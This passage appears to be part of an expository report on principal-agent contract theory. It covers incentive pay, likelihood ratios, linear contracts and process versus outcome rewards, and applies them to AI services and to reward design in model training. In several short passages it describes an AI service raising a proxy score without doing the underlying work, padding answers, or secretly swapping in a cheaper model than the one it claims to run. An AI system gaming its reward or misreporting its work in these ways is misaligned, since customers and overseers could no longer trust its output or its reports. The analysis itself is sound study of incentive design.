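Holmström illustrated the formula with a repairman whose effort $e$ sets the average time before a machine breaks down. The time follows an exponential distribution with mean $e$, and the repairman's utility from a wage $w$ and effort $e$ is $2\sqrt{w} - e^2$. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the formula gives a wage of $(1/4 + x/2)^2$ for a machine that runs for a time $x$. The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine breaks down at once, 1/4 if it lasts the average time of 1/2, and about 1.56 if it lasts for 2. If the principal could see effort, the same $\lambda$ would give a flat wage of 1/4 and twice as much effort.

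Pay follows the evidence of effort because that is the cheapest way to produce the incentive. Holmström thought that reading the formula as a reward for an agent who has probably worked hard was close to how people reason in practice, but he pointed out that it isn't quite accurate. A principal who knows the model can work out what the agent will do under the contract and has nothing left to infer.

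For two levels of effort, $1 - f(x \mid \text{low})/f(x \mid \text{high})$, which Li and Yang call $Z$ and use to design ratings, replaces $f_e/f$. Suppose the service in the three-grade example also has utility $2\sqrt{w}$, loses 1 unit of utility from high effort, and could get a utility of 2 elsewhere. The cheapest wages are then about 0.16, 2.76 and 2.39. The service now gets paid for outstanding reports, but still less than for sound ones.

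### Grossman and Hart's warning

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart warned in 1983 that with more than two actions, the monotone likelihood ratio condition alone does not ensure that pay rises with the result. To induce action $i$ at the lowest cost, pay for result $j$ must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{u'(w_j)} = \lambda + \sum_{k \ne i} \mu_k\left(1 - \frac{f(j \mid k)}{f(j \mid i)}\right),$$

where $\mu_k$ is positive only if the agent is indifferent between action $k$ and the intended one. Under the condition, the term for a less costly action rises with the result, but the term for a more costly action falls. So if the contract has to stop the agent from working harder than the principal wants, it may need to pay less for the best results.

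Grossman and Hart supported the warning with an example. *Monotonicity of Second-Best Optimal Contracts* (Monahan and Vemuri, 1987) reproduces it. Three results have probabilities (2/3, 1/4, 1/12) under low effort, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) under medium effort and (1/12, 1/4, 2/3) under high effort. The condition holds, yet the cheapest contract for medium effort pays about 0, 0.94 and 0.77 for the three results. Monahan and Vemuri found the example flawed because no principal would want medium effort. Inducing it costs 0.54 more than low effort, and high effort costs only a further 0.17. However the principal values the three results, the step from medium to high effort adds at least three quarters as much value as the step from low to medium, so a principal willing to pay for medium effort would go on to high effort. They proved that with three results, under Grossman and Hart's other assumptions,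 the condition ensures that pay never falls for the action the principal wants.

Even when the monotone likelihood ratio condition holds, however, the best contract can pay less for a better result. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues give an example with four actions and six results, worth 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to the principal. The condition holds for every pair of actions, yet the best contract pays about 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0. It induces the second most costly action, because switching to the most costly one would add 0.1 to expected value and 0.2 to cost. Only the most costly action can produce the result worth 5.2, so the contract pays nothing for that result. The agent is risk neutral and has limited liability, so the drop in pay doesn't depend on dislike of risk.

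Part of the difficulty comes from having a short list of possible results. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, proved that when results can take any value in an interval, the condition ensures that at least one optimal contract is non-decreasing, under further technical assumptions.

### Small and large deviations

The pay formula relies on a shortcut that economists call the first-order approach. Its incentive constraint ensures that the agent can't gain from a tiny change in effort, but the agent might still gain from a large one, such as giving up altogether. An AI service can easily make such a change by running a much cheaper model. Holmström left open whether the approach is valid, and Mirrlees had already shown in a paper circulated in 1975 that it can give the wrong answer.

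William Rogerson proved in 1985 that the shortcut is safe if the monotone likelihood ratio condition holds and the distribution function is convex. Convexity here means that the chance of reaching any given level of result rises with effort at a rate that never increases.

Kirkegaard gives a short proof that replaces the true curves for the probabilities and the cost of effort with their tangent lines at the intended effort $e^*$. The agent's expected payoff in this linear problem is also a straight line, which is flat because a tiny change in effort from $e^*$ brings no gain. By convexity, the true chance of reaching each level at any other effort is no higher than in the linear problem. So if pay never falls as the result improves, the agent's true expected pay is no higher either. The true cost is no lower, provided that the cost of effort rises at a rate that never decreases. Therefore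 no other effort gives the agent a higher expected payoff than $e^*$. The proof uses the monotone likelihood ratio condition only to ensure that pay under the contract from the pay formula never falls as the result improves.

Convexity is a strong assumption. It fails when results equal effort plus normal noise, even though the monotone likelihood ratio condition holds. An agent gains little from extra effort when far below a high bar, much more when close to it, and little again once above it. Ian Jewitt replaced convexity with a weaker requirement in 1988, but his proof needs the agent's utility from pay to rise with the result at a rate that never increases. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, point out that this excludes limited liability, because a contract that pays nothing up to some level and then starts to rise makes that rate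 increase where pay begins.

Limited liability is hard to drop when output is normally distributed. The term $f_e/f$ has no lower limit in that case, so very low output is overwhelming evidence of low effort. Mirrlees showed that a principal can exploit this by threatening terrible but very unlikely punishments, and get as close as desired to what would be possible if effort were fully observed. A harsher and rarer punishment is always better, so no best contract exists.

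Azevedo and Wolff therefore keep limited liability and ask when the shortcut works. In their main example, a manager produces output with normal noise and a standard deviation of \$20,000. If the manager's alternative is worth nothing, the best contract pays nothing for output below about \$113,000 and aims for effort worth \$177,000. The manager is then indifferent between that effort and almost none, so a calculation that checked only small deviations would miss the constraint that binds. Once the alternative is worth more than about \$600, the shortcut gives the right contract, because the principal has to pay more generously and working becomes clearly better than giving up. They prove that the shortcut also works more broadly for agents with good enough alternatives, and the monotone likelihood ratio condition is a crucial assumption of that result. With heavy-tailed noise (of the same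 family as the Cauchy noise in the previous section), the shortcut can fail even when the alternative is good, since terrible results are weak evidence about effort and the contract can't punish them much.

### Requiring pay to be monotone

A principal can require rising pay instead of deriving it from the likelihood ratios. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) mentions fairness, regulation and robustness as reasons to do so. In the three-grade example, this requirement rules out the bonus paid only for grade 1. The pass mark becomes the cheapest contract, and the requirement costs the customer 0.54. Under such a requirement, stochastic dominance is enough to ensure that no permitted contract rewards low effort more than high effort.

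In 1990, Robert Innes studied a related requirement for contracts between an investor and an entrepreneur who raises money from them, that the investor's return never fall as profit rises. Without it, an entrepreneur just short of a large bonus could secretly borrow money to inflate profit, and an investor might gain from sabotaging the firm. If both are risk neutral, the entrepreneur has limited liability, and the monotone likelihood ratio condition holds, the best contract under this requirement is debt. The investor takes all profit up to a fixed amount, and the entrepreneur keeps the rest.

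In the ten-test example from the previous section, suppose each pass is worth 1 to the principal and high effort costs the agent 1 more than low effort. Without Innes's requirement, the cheapest contract that induces high effort pays 9.87 for a perfect score and nothing otherwise, or 1.06 on average. The principal would keep 9 when the agent passes nine tests but only 0.13 when it passes all ten, and an agent with nine passes would have a very strong reason to get the last one by any means. The requirement limits the reward for each extra pass to 1. The best contract then gives the agent the full value of passes above about 6.9, and costs 1.26 on average. Paying half the value of every pass would also induce high effort, but would cost 4 on average.

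Innes's approach avoids some bad incentives but still relies on the likelihood ratios. The case for debt depends on better results being stronger evidence of effort, which is why debt rewards the agent only for results at the top of the range. Gottlieb and Moreira (2021) use the same condition to extend the result to agents with private information about their costs and abilities. Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, obtain debt from a weaker condition on how the returns to incentives vary with luck, but they still assume risk neutrality and limited liability.

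### Linear pay when some actions are unknown

The contracts so far all assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. In Gabriel Carroll's 2015 model, the principal knows only some of the actions, the agent may have any others as well, and the principal judges a contract by the worst that could happen. The best contract is then a linear one, which pays the agent a fixed share of the result's value.

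The table at the start of the report shows why linear pay protects the principal. High effort yields 6 on average and costs the agent 2, so a 57.7% share leaves the agent about 1.46 after costs. The agent will switch to a newly discovered action only if that action pays at least as much. Since the principal gets 42.3 cents for every 57.7 cents the agent is paid, the principal always gets at least 1.07. The contract (0, 0, 3), which was best when the principal knew all three actions, guarantees less. It leaves the agent 0.5 after costs, so the agent would switch to a free action that yields the good result slightly more than one time in six and the bad result otherwise. The principal would then get about 0.67.

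The guarantee can reduce what the principal earns. If there are no hidden actions, the best linear contract earns the principal 3, compared with 3.5 for (0, 0, 3). Dütting and colleagues proved that with $n$ actions, the best contract can earn up to $n$ times as much as the best linear one, and that the monotone likelihood ratio condition doesn't improve this bound. They also gave a different argument for linear pay, in which the principal knows each action's cost and average value but not its full distribution of results.

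Neither argument needs the monotone likelihood ratio condition, but both assume that the contract pays a share of what the principal values. If it pays a share of a proxy score instead, the guarantee applies only to the score. If the agent then finds an action, unknown to the principal, that raises the score without doing the work, the argument does not protect true quality. Judging contracts by their worst case is also a very cautious standard. Carroll saw the result mainly as a way to make the robustness of linear contracts precise, rather than as a literal description of how principals think.

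### Agents who can choose any distribution

The models above let the agent choose from a limited list or scale of actions. In *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024) instead let the agent choose any probability distribution over results, at a cost the principal knows. They assume that the cost changes smoothly with the distribution, and that a distribution costs at least as much as any other it dominates.

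In this model evidence about effort plays almost no role in the wage. The agent can move a little probability from any result to any other, so the contract has to remove the temptation to do so for every pair of results the agent is supposed to produce. It does that by paying

$$u(w(x)) = c_\mu(x) + m,$$

where $c_\mu(x)$ is the agent's marginal cost of making result $x$ slightly more likely, starting from the intended distribution $\mu$ (not the multiplier above), and $m$ is a constant. Every distribution has a contract that induces it. Pay also never falls across the results the agent actually produces. If some worse result paid more than a better one, the agent could move probability to the worse result, earn more and spend no more.

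Suppose the service in the three-grade example had this freedom, cared only about expected income, and faced a cost equal to half the square of its average grade. The customer would pay 0, 1.2 and 2.4 for the three grades to get the high-effort distribution, which has an average of 1.2. The customer would now pay more for grade 2 than for grade 1, although grade 2 was weaker evidence of effort in the original example. If the customer offered the earlier bonus of 2.86 for grade 1 only, the service would produce only sound reports.

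The result depends on the agent's flexibility, and Georgiadis and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may be much less flexible. Agents only need to be able to make small changes around the intended distribution, but Georgiadis and colleagues' method doesn't apply to most versions of the model behind the pay formula, where more effort shifts the whole distribution in a fixed way.

The assumption that better distributions cost more can also fail, and the KL penalty used in training is an example. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) cites two economic models in which the agent's cost is the KL divergence from a starting distribution. Under this cost any move away from the start is expensive, even a move towards worse results. A policy that exactly maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model satisfies

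$$r(x) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \text{constant},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities of output $x$ under the trained policy and the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, moving a model from the low-effort to the high-effort distribution of the three-grade example would take rewards of 0, 2.48 and 1.79, with the highest reward for the middle grade.

The same equation means that the likelihood ratio of the trained model to the reference model always rises with the reward at the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. This would be true of any reward, including one for length alone, so it is not evidence that a high-reward output took more effort or has higher true quality.

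## How informative a reward must be

The monotone likelihood ratio condition concerns which results indicate more effort, but how strongly they indicate it also matters. Passing a single test and passing 80 out of 100 tests can both indicate high effort, but the second is far stronger evidence, and a principal who can use it pays much less for the same effort.

### The smallest sufficient payment

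In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) calculate how much more a principal must pay when the evidence of effort is weak. In one example, a hospital pays a provider to train a classifier for triaging patients. The provider can save money by labelling less data, and the hospital sees only how accurate the finished classifier is. Because the hospital has a fixed budget, it minimizes the largest payment the contract could require, whereas the principals in the previous section minimized the average payment.

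These two aims can lead to very different contracts. Suppose the principal in the ten-test example (pass rates of 0.6 and 0.8) runs 100 tests instead. The contract with the lowest average payment still rewards only a perfect score. A high-effort agent achieves this about once in five billion attempts, so the bonus would have to be about five billion times the cost of effort. Saig and colleagues regard such contracts as impractical because even a slight dislike of risk would make an agent ignore them.

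Suppose the agent has two actions with result distributions $f_1$ and $f_2$ and costs $c_1 < c_2$, and payments can't be negative. The smallest maximum payment that induces the costlier action is

$$B = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{d_{TV}(f_1, f_2)},$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

To prove this, write $t(j)$ for the payment for result $j$. High effort raises the agent's expected pay by the sum of $t(j)[f_2(j) - f_1(j)]$ over all results. Every payment is between 0 and $B$, so this sum is largest when the contract pays $B$ for every result that is more likely under high effort and nothing for the rest. The sum then equals $B$ times the total variation distance. It must be at least the cost difference, so $B$ must be at least the cost difference divided by the total variation distance.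 The contract just described induces high effort when $B$ equals this value, so this is the smallest possible $B$.

For the tests above, with high effort costing 1 more than low effort, the formula gives these contracts:

| Number of tests | Passes needed for payment | Total variation distance | Payment | Average payment under high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.51 | 1.96 | 1.33 |
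| 100 | 71 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

With one test, the principal must offer 5 for effort that costs 1. With 100 tests, the payment is close to what the principal would pay if effort were visible.

These savings depend on the two levels of effort being far apart. If an agent reduces its effort only slightly, so that its pass rate drops from 80% to 79%, the change is much harder to detect. Even with 100 tests, the total variation distance between the two distributions of test results is only about 0.1.

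In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a company that pays people to compare language-model outputs, the usual source of data for reward models. The company checks $n$ of an annotator's labels and pays according to the results. Its loss, compared with being able to see effort, shrinks as $n$ grows. If annotators can choose only among a few levels of effort, the loss under two-level pay shrinks exponentially, as Frick and colleagues showed in 2023. Liu and colleagues prove that if effort is continuous, the loss under two-level pay shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 then cuts the loss by a factor of about 14, compared with about 100 if pay rises linearly with measured quality.

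### Contracts as hypothesis tests

A statistician would judge whether an agent had worked by using a hypothesis test, a rule that classifies effort as low or high based on the result. A false positive is a classification of high effort when the agent slacked, and a false negative is a classification of low effort when the agent worked.

Any contract that pays either $B$ or nothing is also such a test, with payment as the declaration of high effort. A low-effort agent gets paid with a probability equal to the false positive rate, and a high-effort agent with a probability of 1 minus the false negative rate. Incentive compatibility therefore requires

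$$B\,(1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}) \ge c_2 - c_1.$$

The lower the sum of the two error rates, the smaller the payment can be. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the test with the lowest sum declares high effort whenever the likelihood ratio is at least 1, and its error rates add up to 1 minus the total variation distance. Saig and colleagues prove that a contract has the smallest maximum payment exactly when the matching test is the most powerful one. With ten tests and a pass mark of 8, the false positive rate is 17% and the false negative rate is 32%, which add up to 49%.

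So the cheapest contract under a cap on payments is the one that a principal trying to infer effort would have written.

### When a pass mark is best

The total variation formula holds whatever the order of the results. With two levels of effort, the monotone likelihood ratio condition also implies that the agent earns the payment for any result at or above a pass mark. Under this condition the likelihood ratio never falls as results improve, so it crosses 1 only once.

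The best contract can have a pass mark even when the full condition fails, because the formula depends only on whether each ratio is above or below 1. In the three-grade example the condition fails, but only grade 0 has a ratio below 1, so a pass mark at grade 1 still gives the smallest maximum payment (2.50, compared with 2.86 for the bonus on grade 1 alone). With Cauchy noise, the ratio is above 1 for every result above the midpoint between the typical results of low and high effort, so the best contract again sets a pass mark, at that midpoint.

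With three or more levels of effort, even the full condition does not guarantee that the best contract is a pass mark. Saig and colleagues give an example with ten tests, where the three effort levels have pass rates of 50%, 65% and 80% and cost the agent 0, 0.45 and 1. The principal wants the highest effort. A pass mark of 8 would need a payment of 1.60, because with any less the agent would do better making no effort. A pass mark of 7 would need 1.51, because with any less the agent would do better making moderate effort. The best contract pays 1.10 for seven passes and 1.46 for eight or more. It pays less for seven because exactly seven passes are more likely under high effort than under no effort, but most likely under moderate effort.

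Saig and colleagues restore the pass mark by adding a condition of diminishing returns. It applies to the lowest score that is at least as likely under the highest effort as under the next-highest. The chance of reaching that score must be a concave function of cost, meaning that each extra unit of spending adds no more to the chance than the previous one did. The next-highest effort is then the most tempting alternative, so a contract that deters it deters all the others, and the two-action formula gives the payment. The example breaks this condition. The score there is 8, and the chance of reaching it rises from 5% to 26% to 68% as effort increases, a gain of 46 percentage points per unit of cost for the first step and 76 for the second.

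### Learning curves and overestimated accuracy

Saig and colleagues tested their contracts on a public database of learning curves, which record how a classifier's accuracy improves with the number of training examples. The provider's effort was the size of the training set, from 16 examples to about 33,000, and the outcome was the number of correct answers on a separate validation set. Across learning methods and target levels of effort, the best contract had a pass mark in more than 85% of cases. Restricting the search to simple contracts generally raised the required budget by less than 1%.

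A larger validation set reduced the required budget, as the formula predicts, though the budget stayed above the cost of training. Two methods with equal average accuracy can also require very different budgets. On a dataset of handwritten digits, a neural network and a method based on decision trees both reached about 94% accuracy with roughly 23,000 examples. Someone training the classifier themselves would have no reason to prefer either method, but a client delegating the work would need a far larger budget for the decision trees, because the budget depends on how easily the client can distinguish the results of different training sets.

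In practice a client doesn't know the learning curve, so in further experiments the client estimated it by fitting a curve to results from a small pilot dataset and extrapolating to larger ones. When the client underestimated attainable accuracy, the loss in accuracy grew gradually with the size of the error. But even a slight overestimate made accuracy collapse, because the provider's best response was to use the smallest dataset available.

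The ten-test example shows where the asymmetry comes from. Suppose the true pass rate under high effort is 80%, but the principal believes it is 79%. The formula then gives a payment of 2.08 for eight or more passes, instead of 1.96. The agent still chooses high effort, and the principal overpays by 6%. If the principal believes the rate is 81%, the payment is only 1.85. High effort then raises the agent's expected pay by 0.94 but costs 1, so the agent chooses low effort. Because the cheapest contract leaves the agent exactly indifferent between high and low effort, even a slight overestimate of the pass rate under high effort makes the payment too low. A principal unsure of the curve can guard against this by paying somewhat more than the formula requires.

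### When little effort is needed for a good result

The total variation distance is also small when low effort already produces good results. If an AI service passes a check 98% of the time with a cheap model and 99% of the time with an expensive one, it would collect any bonus for a pass almost as often with the cheap model.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse this problem for people who work with AI assistants. (Bastani and Cachon had described a special case in 2025.) The assistant proposes an answer to each task and is wrong with probability $p$. The worker can submit the answer unchecked or make an effort $e$, which catches a wrong answer with probability $q(e)$. The submitted answer is then correct with probability

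$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e)).$$

Checking makes a difference only when the assistant is wrong, so it raises accuracy by $p\,q(e)$. Suppose that checking costs the worker 1 per task and catches 90% of errors. To make checking worthwhile, a bonus for each correct answer then has to be about 11 if the assistant errs 10% of the time, 111 if it errs 1% of the time, and 1,111 if it errs 0.1% of the time. The required bonus therefore rises as the assistant improves, and the worker collects most of it on tasks where the assistant was already right.

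Yin and colleagues prove that, for risk-neutral workers whose pay is linear in accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the assistant's error rate. For any other rule under which pay rises with accuracy, their lower bound for these workers grows in proportion to $\log(1/p)$. The logarithm makes sense if a single pay schedule has to sustain effort at every error rate. Expected pay must then rise with accuracy at a rate of at least some constant divided by $p$ near an accuracy of $1-p$, and integrating that rate as $p$ shrinks gives a logarithm. This bound grows much more slowly than $1/p$, but it also goes to infinity as $p$ approaches zero.

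Judging a large batch of work at once reduces the payment needed. In 10,000 tasks with an error rate of 1%, an idle worker leaves about 100 mistakes and a diligent one about 10. The two workers are easy to tell apart, so a worker who must check either everything or nothing needs only slightly more than 1 per task. But the batch has to grow in proportion to $1/p$ to keep this advantage, and in the model of Yin and colleagues the number of tasks is fixed.

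They propose planting errors. With probability $\rho$, the principal makes the assistant give a wrong answer to a task whose solution the principal already knows, and pays a bonus $b$ if the worker corrects it. The marginal reward for effort then depends on $\rho$ rather than on $p$. If $q(e) = e$, effort costs $e^2/2$ and the worker doesn't mind risk, the worker's best choice of effort is $\rho b$. Planting errors in 10% of tasks with a bonus of 8 produces an effort of 0.8 for an average payment of 0.64 per task, however accurate the assistant is. The scheme fails if workers can recognise the planted errors, so these have to resemble the assistant's natural mistakes.

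### What another signal is worth

Planted errors create a new signal about effort. Holmström's informativeness principle, from the same 1979 paper as the pay formula, gives a general test of whether another signal is worth using. Suppose the principal sees a signal $y$ as well as the result $x$. The signal has value exactly when, once $x$ is known, the distribution of $y$ still depends on what the agent did. If it does not, $x$ is a sufficient statistic for effort. Holmström concluded that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off.

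The principle follows from the pay formula. With two signals, the wage depends on $f_e(x,y \mid e)/f(x,y \mid e)$. If the result is a sufficient statistic, the density splits into $f(x \mid e)\,g(y \mid x)$, where $g$ does not contain effort. It then cancels, leaving

$$\frac{f_e(x,y \mid e)}{f(x,y \mid e)} = \frac{f_e(x \mid e)}{f(x \mid e)},$$

and the best wage ignores $y$. Making pay depend on $y$ would only add risk. If the result is not a sufficient statistic, the ratio varies with $y$ for some results, and so should the wage.

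In the ten-test example, the tests are independent and equally hard, so the number of passes is a sufficient statistic, and a list of which tests the program passed would add no information about effort. In the earlier variant where the testing machine sometimes crashes and records a zero, a log of crashes helps interpret a zero, even though the log alone is no evidence of effort. A zero with a crash has a likelihood ratio of 1, while a zero without one has a ratio of about 0.001. A risk-averse agent would accept lower average pay if the contract didn't punish it for crashes.

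Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, show an exception to the principle: when payments can't be negative, an informative signal can be worthless. In their example, neither party dislikes risk. Success has probability 2/3 under high effort and 1/4 under low effort, and a signal is informative about effort only when the agent fails. Two kinds of failure have likelihood ratios of 1/3 and 2/3, while every success has a ratio of 8/3. The best contract pays for success and gives nothing for either kind of failure, so the principal can't use the distinction between failures. For the same reason, the crash log is useless under a contract that pays nothing for a score of zero.

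More generally, under these assumptions a signal has value only if it distinguishes between cases in which the contract would otherwise pay. The result changes if payments also can't exceed the value of the output. If the monotone likelihood ratio condition holds as well, the agent gets everything above some level of output and nothing below it, and information about effort has value only when output is at that level. Chaigneau and colleagues infer that a principal should investigate middling results rather than very bad or very good ones.

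The informativeness principle can also fail when the first-order approach fails, because a signal may be informative about small changes in effort but not about the large change that tempts the agent. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that, except in knife-edge cases, any signal that is informative about every possible deviation still has value.

### Steps and final answers

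Whether to reward a language model's reasoning steps (process supervision) or only its final answers (outcome supervision) depends partly on how informative each signal is. If a model can reach right answers by guessing or by faulty reasoning, the final answer is not a sufficient statistic for careful work.

Suppose careful work produces a right answer 80% of the time and careless work 60% of the time. Of the right answers, 95% have valid reasoning after careful work and 50% after careless work. Paying for right answers alone requires 5 times the extra cost of care. Paying only for right answers with valid reasoning raises the difference in probability from 0.20 to 0.46 and requires 2.2 times the extra cost. This signal keeps its value under limited liability, because it separates good work from bad among results that would otherwise earn the payment. (The calculation assumes that someone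 can judge the steps accurately and at no cost.)

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on mathematics problems in 2022, but *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) provided the best-known early evidence for rewarding steps. The researchers trained reward models on the same solutions to mathematics problems, labelled either step by step or only by outcome, and used each model to choose the best of 500 new solutions. The model trained on step labels chose better at every amount of training data. Part of the advantage over checking final answers arose because such checks also reward solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. But step labels also beat outcome labels that took account of the reasoning. Developers have since trained successful reasoning models mainly on outcomes, so the need for step labels looks less clear than it did in 2023.

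How informative a reward is in a contract doesn't determine how much data a learner needs, because a contract designer knows the probabilities, while a learner has to work out from examples which steps were good. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether outcome supervision makes this much harder. They consider a fixed dataset of attempts, each with $H$ steps, where every step has a hidden reward and the learner sees only the total. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the fitted totals match the observed ones as closely as possible, then treats the fitted rewards as if they had been observed.

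The fitted rewards may be accurate for the attempts in the data but not for those of a better policy. Suppose there are two options at each of 50 steps, the data come from choosing at random, and the best policy always chooses the first option. The best policy takes each right step twice as often as random choice does, but it produces the full sequence of right steps $2^{50}$ times as often. Jia and colleagues prove that the error can be bounded using the per-step ratio of 2, where a naive analysis would use $2^{50}$. Outcome supervision therefore needs more data than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

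They also show how to turn outcomes into step rewards. If the learner can restart an attempt from any point and see how it ends, it can score a step by how much that step changes the expected final reward under some policy. They prove that this change, called the advantage, is a valid step reward whichever policy the learner uses to measure it. Scoring a step by the expected final reward after the step, without subtracting the expected final reward before it, can lead to worse policies.

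Ren and Xie (2026) later showed, in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, that a learner who sees only totals needs a number of attempts proportional to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so seeing only the total adds one factor of $H$.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner who gathers new data while learning, as language models do in training. They too find that outcomes are nearly as good as step rewards when a suitable set of data could cover all the policies under consideration. Without that assumption, the gap can be exponential. They construct problems with only two steps and a reward that depends on $d$ unknown numbers, where a learner needs roughly $d^2$ attempts with step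 rewards but exponentially many in $d$ with outcomes alone.

The reassuring results mostly assume that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Many tasks for AI systems don't fit this assumption, since one wrong step can ruin a whole proof or program. Ren and Xie prove that when an attempt succeeds only if every step does, learning from a fixed dataset of outcomes can take on the order of $2^H$ attempts, where $H$ is the number of steps. In the hard cases, almost every attempt in the data fails, and a failure contains almost no information about which step was wrong. With 20 steps, their bound implies that a learner may need about 260,000 attempts to get reasonably close to the best policy.

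The total variation formula gives a similar result for effort on a single step. Suppose effort raises the chance of getting one step right from 95% to 100%. A reward for that step has to be 20 times the cost of the effort. If the agent is rewarded only for getting all 20 steps right, the reward has to be 53 times the cost when the agent gets each of the other steps right 95% of the time, and about 10 million times the cost when it gets each of them right only half the time. Outcome rewards are therefore much more practical for a model that already succeeds fairly often than for one that almost never does.

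Training on example solutions with every step written out is another way to avoid the problem of length. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that for a broad range of simple models, the number of such examples a learner needs doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. But this result is about imitating good reasoning, so someone has to supply that reasoning first.

A reward for outcomes can also teach a model to track which steps are correct without anyone labelling them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that reads an input, writes its thoughts and then predicts an outcome. It proves that the thoughts must contain information about which steps are correct if the predictions are accurate, the outcome is hard to guess from the input alone, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome.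 If a shortcut in the input reveals the outcome, or if wrong steps often lead to right answers, the model can earn the reward without tracking the steps.

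## AI agents as paid contractors

The hidden-action model applies most directly to a company that sells answers from a language model, because the company privately chooses which model and how many tokens to use, and pays for both. The main doubt is whether more spending reliably produces better answers. If it doesn't, the monotone likelihood ratio condition can't hold.

### Payment per token

Suppose a service charges 2 cents per thousand tokens. The large model that the customer expects costs the service 1.6 cents per thousand tokens to run, and a small model costs 0.5. The service earns 0.4 cents per thousand tokens with the large model and 1.5 with the small one, so substituting the small model nearly quadruples its margin. It earns still more by writing longer answers. Lower quality reduces its income only if customers notice and leave.

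Customers may not notice when a provider substitutes one model for another. Saig and colleagues, in their 2026 work on adaptive contracts, cite Cai and colleagues, who studied many detection methods and concluded that substitution is hard to detect from the answers alone. However, there is stronger evidence that providers have an incentive to cheat than that they do cheat. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Clause for Concern* (2025) that no one had officially acknowledged misreporting which model a service runs.

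### A share of the value

Sreenivas and Larson study a customer who pays a share $\alpha$ of the output's value instead. They assume that a model's accuracy after $x$ tokens is

$$q(x) = M\,(1 - e^{-kx}),$$

where $M$ is the highest accuracy the model can reach and $k$ sets how quickly it gets there. With $k = 0.005$, the first 139 tokens bring the model halfway to its ceiling, and the next 139 close half of the remaining gap.

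If each token costs $c$, the service earns $\alpha q(x) - cx$. One more token adds $\alpha M k e^{-kx}$ to its pay, an amount that shrinks as $x$ grows, so the service stops when this equals $c$:

$$x^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\alpha}{\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{c}{Mk}.$$

The activation threshold $\tau$ is the share at which the service's extra pay from the first token equals that token's cost. At a lower share, the service spends nothing. At a higher share $\alpha$, its accuracy is $M(1 - \tau/\alpha)$, and the customer keeps $(1-\alpha)M(1-\tau/\alpha)$. A larger share increases accuracy but reduces the fraction the customer keeps. The customer keeps the most at $\alpha = \sqrt{\tau}$.

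If a model has a ceiling of 80%, $k = 0.005$, and each token costs 0.016 times what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the customer, then $\tau = 0.04$ and the best share is 0.2.

| Share paid to the service | Tokens spent | Accuracy (%) | Customer keeps | Service's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 183 | 48.0 | 43.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 322 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 7.6 |
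| 0.5 | 505 | 73.6 | 36.8 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 644 | 76.8 | 0 | 66.5 |

A service that kept the full value would use 644 tokens, which is the efficient amount. At the share that is best for the customer, it uses exactly half that for any $\tau$, because $\ln(1/\sqrt{\tau})$ is half of $\ln(1/\tau)$. The two parties together then get 58.8 instead of 66.5, only about 11.5% less, because the later tokens add little.

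This model doesn't need the monotone likelihood ratio condition. Accuracy is a fixed function of the AI model and the tokens, and the customer observes it, so there is no noisy evidence to interpret. A customer who knew the curve could therefore offer slightly more than 10.3 (the cost of 644 tokens) for 76.8% accuracy and nothing for less, and would keep almost all of the 66.5. The loss arises because Sreenivas and Larson allow only linear contracts, not because effort is hidden.

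Linear pay makes more sense when the customer grades only a few answers and measured accuracy is noisy, because a risk-neutral service cares only about its average pay. The monotone likelihood ratio condition is relevant in that case. If more effort raises accuracy, and the service answers 16 questions independently with the same chance of success on each, the condition holds for the number of correct answers, as it did for the ten tests.

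### Choosing between two models

With two models available, the service uses whichever earns it more at the share on offer. A small, cheap model often becomes profitable at a lower share than a large one. The service then uses the small model up to some switching share $\theta$ and the large one above it. If $\theta$ would be greater than 1, no share of the value is enough to make the service switch. If the large model becomes profitable first, the service always uses it, because the large model also has the higher ceiling. (Many models also need some tokens before they produce any answer at all, which adds a fixed cost and can change these comparisons.)

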